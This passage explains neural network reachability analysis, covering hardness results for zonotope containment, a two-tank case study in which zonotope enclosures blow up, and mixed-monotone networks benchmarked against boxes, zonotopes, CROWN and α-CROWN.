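The obvious way to test whether one zonotope contains another is to check every corner of the inner one. With p generators in d dimensions, there are on the order of pᵈ⁻¹ corners. For 100 generators, that is about 10⁴ in three dimensions and 10¹⁸ in ten. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d for any algorithm, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential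 time. Exact measurement is therefore realistic only in a few dimensions.

The true output set of a neural network is also unknown. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network to within a constant factor is NP-hard, so no efficient method can give a reliable tightness ratio for every network.

Results for approximate containment tests are more encouraging. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, prove an accuracy guarantee for Sadraddini and Tedrake's linear program, which had already worked well in practice. According to Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, the linear program's result is within a factor of order √p of the correct one. Their randomized algorithm achieves a factor of order √(d/log d), which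 does not depend on the number of generators. No efficient algorithm can do better if it can only test whether individual points belong to the outer set.

Comparing widths in many directions is usually enough for a diagnosis. The largest width ratio found is a lower limit on s. The directions should include slanted ones, because boxing a zonotope's generators leaves its widths along the axes unchanged.

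### A tank model whose enclosure explodes

Fingerhut and colleagues report a case in which several of these tests apply. Water flows into one tank, from there into a second, and then out. The fill levels follow

dx₁/dt = −0.5√x₁ + 0.12u and dx₂/dt = 0.4√x₁ − 0.3√x₂,

where u is a constant inflow. They trained ordinary eight-layer networks to predict both levels four seconds ahead and applied each network repeatedly to its own output. The program passed a zonotope from step to step without boxing it, and used Girard's rule to reduce it to order 20 after each step. Three trained networks with 20 starting sets each gave 60 runs.

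The median size of the enclosure passed 10⁶ after 11 steps and reached 2.9 · 10³⁷ after 30. Meanwhile, the spread of the 2,000 sampled trajectories shrank by more than four orders of magnitude. With only two state variables, the samples can hardly have missed an expansion of this size, so the growth is an artifact of the enclosure.

The program kept the zonotope between steps, so boxing is not the cause either. The zonotope also records how the two levels depend on shared symbols, which rules out the plain dependency problem of interval arithmetic. The remaining possible causes are order reduction and abstraction error.

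To test the effect of order reduction, Fingerhut and colleagues repeated the computation with orders of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the enclosure about ten times smaller after 20 steps, with little change between 100 and 200. But the median step at which the enclosure first became more than 100 times as large as the sampled set stayed the same. The same was true of networks trained on a pendulum.

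Between steps 11 and 30, the median enclosure grew by a factor of roughly 45 per step, so the tenfold improvement from the higher order offsets less than one step of growth. Order reduction contributes to the excess but is not its main cause.

The main cause is probably abstraction error at the activation functions, but this is an inference by elimination, since the experiment directly tested only order reduction. Other results support it. With three-layer networks, which have fewer activations, every enclosure stayed finite, and the ratio rose only from 1.3 to 4.3 over 33 steps. In the eight-layer runs, 41 enclosures exceeded a size of 1,000 and 19 stayed below 10. A threshold like the one in the shrink test would produce such a split, although differences between the networks could too.

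In a separate experiment with eight-layer networks, making the input set 100 times as wide increased the ratio of the zonotope's size to the input radius twelvefold. If the errors were purely linear, this ratio would not have changed. Repeating the tank runs from smaller starting sets would directly test whether abstraction error is responsible. If it is, the enclosures should start to contract below some size.

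### Networks built from two increasing parts

As a remedy, Fingerhut and colleagues propose changing the network. Their mixed-monotone network computes g(x) − h(x), where g and h are subnetworks with non-negative weights and increasing activation functions. Raising an input therefore never lowers g or h. If the input box has lower corner a and upper corner b, the output lies between g(a) − h(b) and g(b) − h(a). Evaluating both subnetworks at the two corners gives the enclosure.

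The bound depends on how the network splits a function into a difference g − h of increasing functions. For example, 1 − |x − 1| has the range [0, 1] on [0, 2]. With g = x and h = 2 max(x − 1, 0), the bound is [−2, 2]. With g = min(x, 1) and h = max(x − 1, 0), it is [−1, 1]. The paper proves that the width can't be less than the function's total variation, which is 2 here because the function rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so no other choice of g and h gives a narrower bound. The remaining looseness comes from the dependency problem, because the subtraction treats g and h as independent although both depend on x. Splitting the interval at 1 makes the second bound exact.

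Training can find a good division if the loss includes the width of the enclosure. This resembles certified training but needs no set propagation. On the tank model with three layers, a small weight on this term reduced the ratio from 1.88 to 1.000 and barely reduced accuracy. A weight 100 times as large lowered R², the share of variance that the network explains, from 0.9998 to 0.865.

The next table compares four methods on the same mixed-monotone networks, trained without the width term to imitate sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x. It lists the average ratio of each method's bound to the sampled range, for inputs within 0.05 of a given value.

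| Layers | Boxes | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

Zonotope and CROWN bounds get looser with depth, as expected when abstraction errors accumulate. α-CROWN stays almost exact because it optimizes the lines that bound each activation. Here, non-negative weights prevent wrapping inside each subnetwork, and interval bound propagation gives the same result as evaluating the two corners. The results in the box column therefore don't carry over to ordinary networks, where boxes usually get much looser with depth. At eight layers, the corner method was 32 times as fast as zonotopes and about 20,000 times as fast as α-CROWN.

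On the tank model, boxes from mixed-monotone networks stayed close to the sampled set over many steps. The exploding zonotopes came from ordinary networks, so both the network and the method differed in this comparison. The tanks also suit boxes unusually well because, with a constant inflow, raising either level never lowers a later level. The true map is therefore monotone, and boxes do not wrap. The result would not carry over to a system that rotates.

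The architecture has other limits. Fingerhut and colleagues tested it only on regression, where its average R² was at most 0.011 below that of ordinary networks. They tested it over several steps only on the tanks. With two or three layers, its boxes were much looser than zonotopes. The enclosure bounds the network's predictions, not the water in the tanks, so a guarantee for the physical system would also need a proven limit on the model's error at every step.
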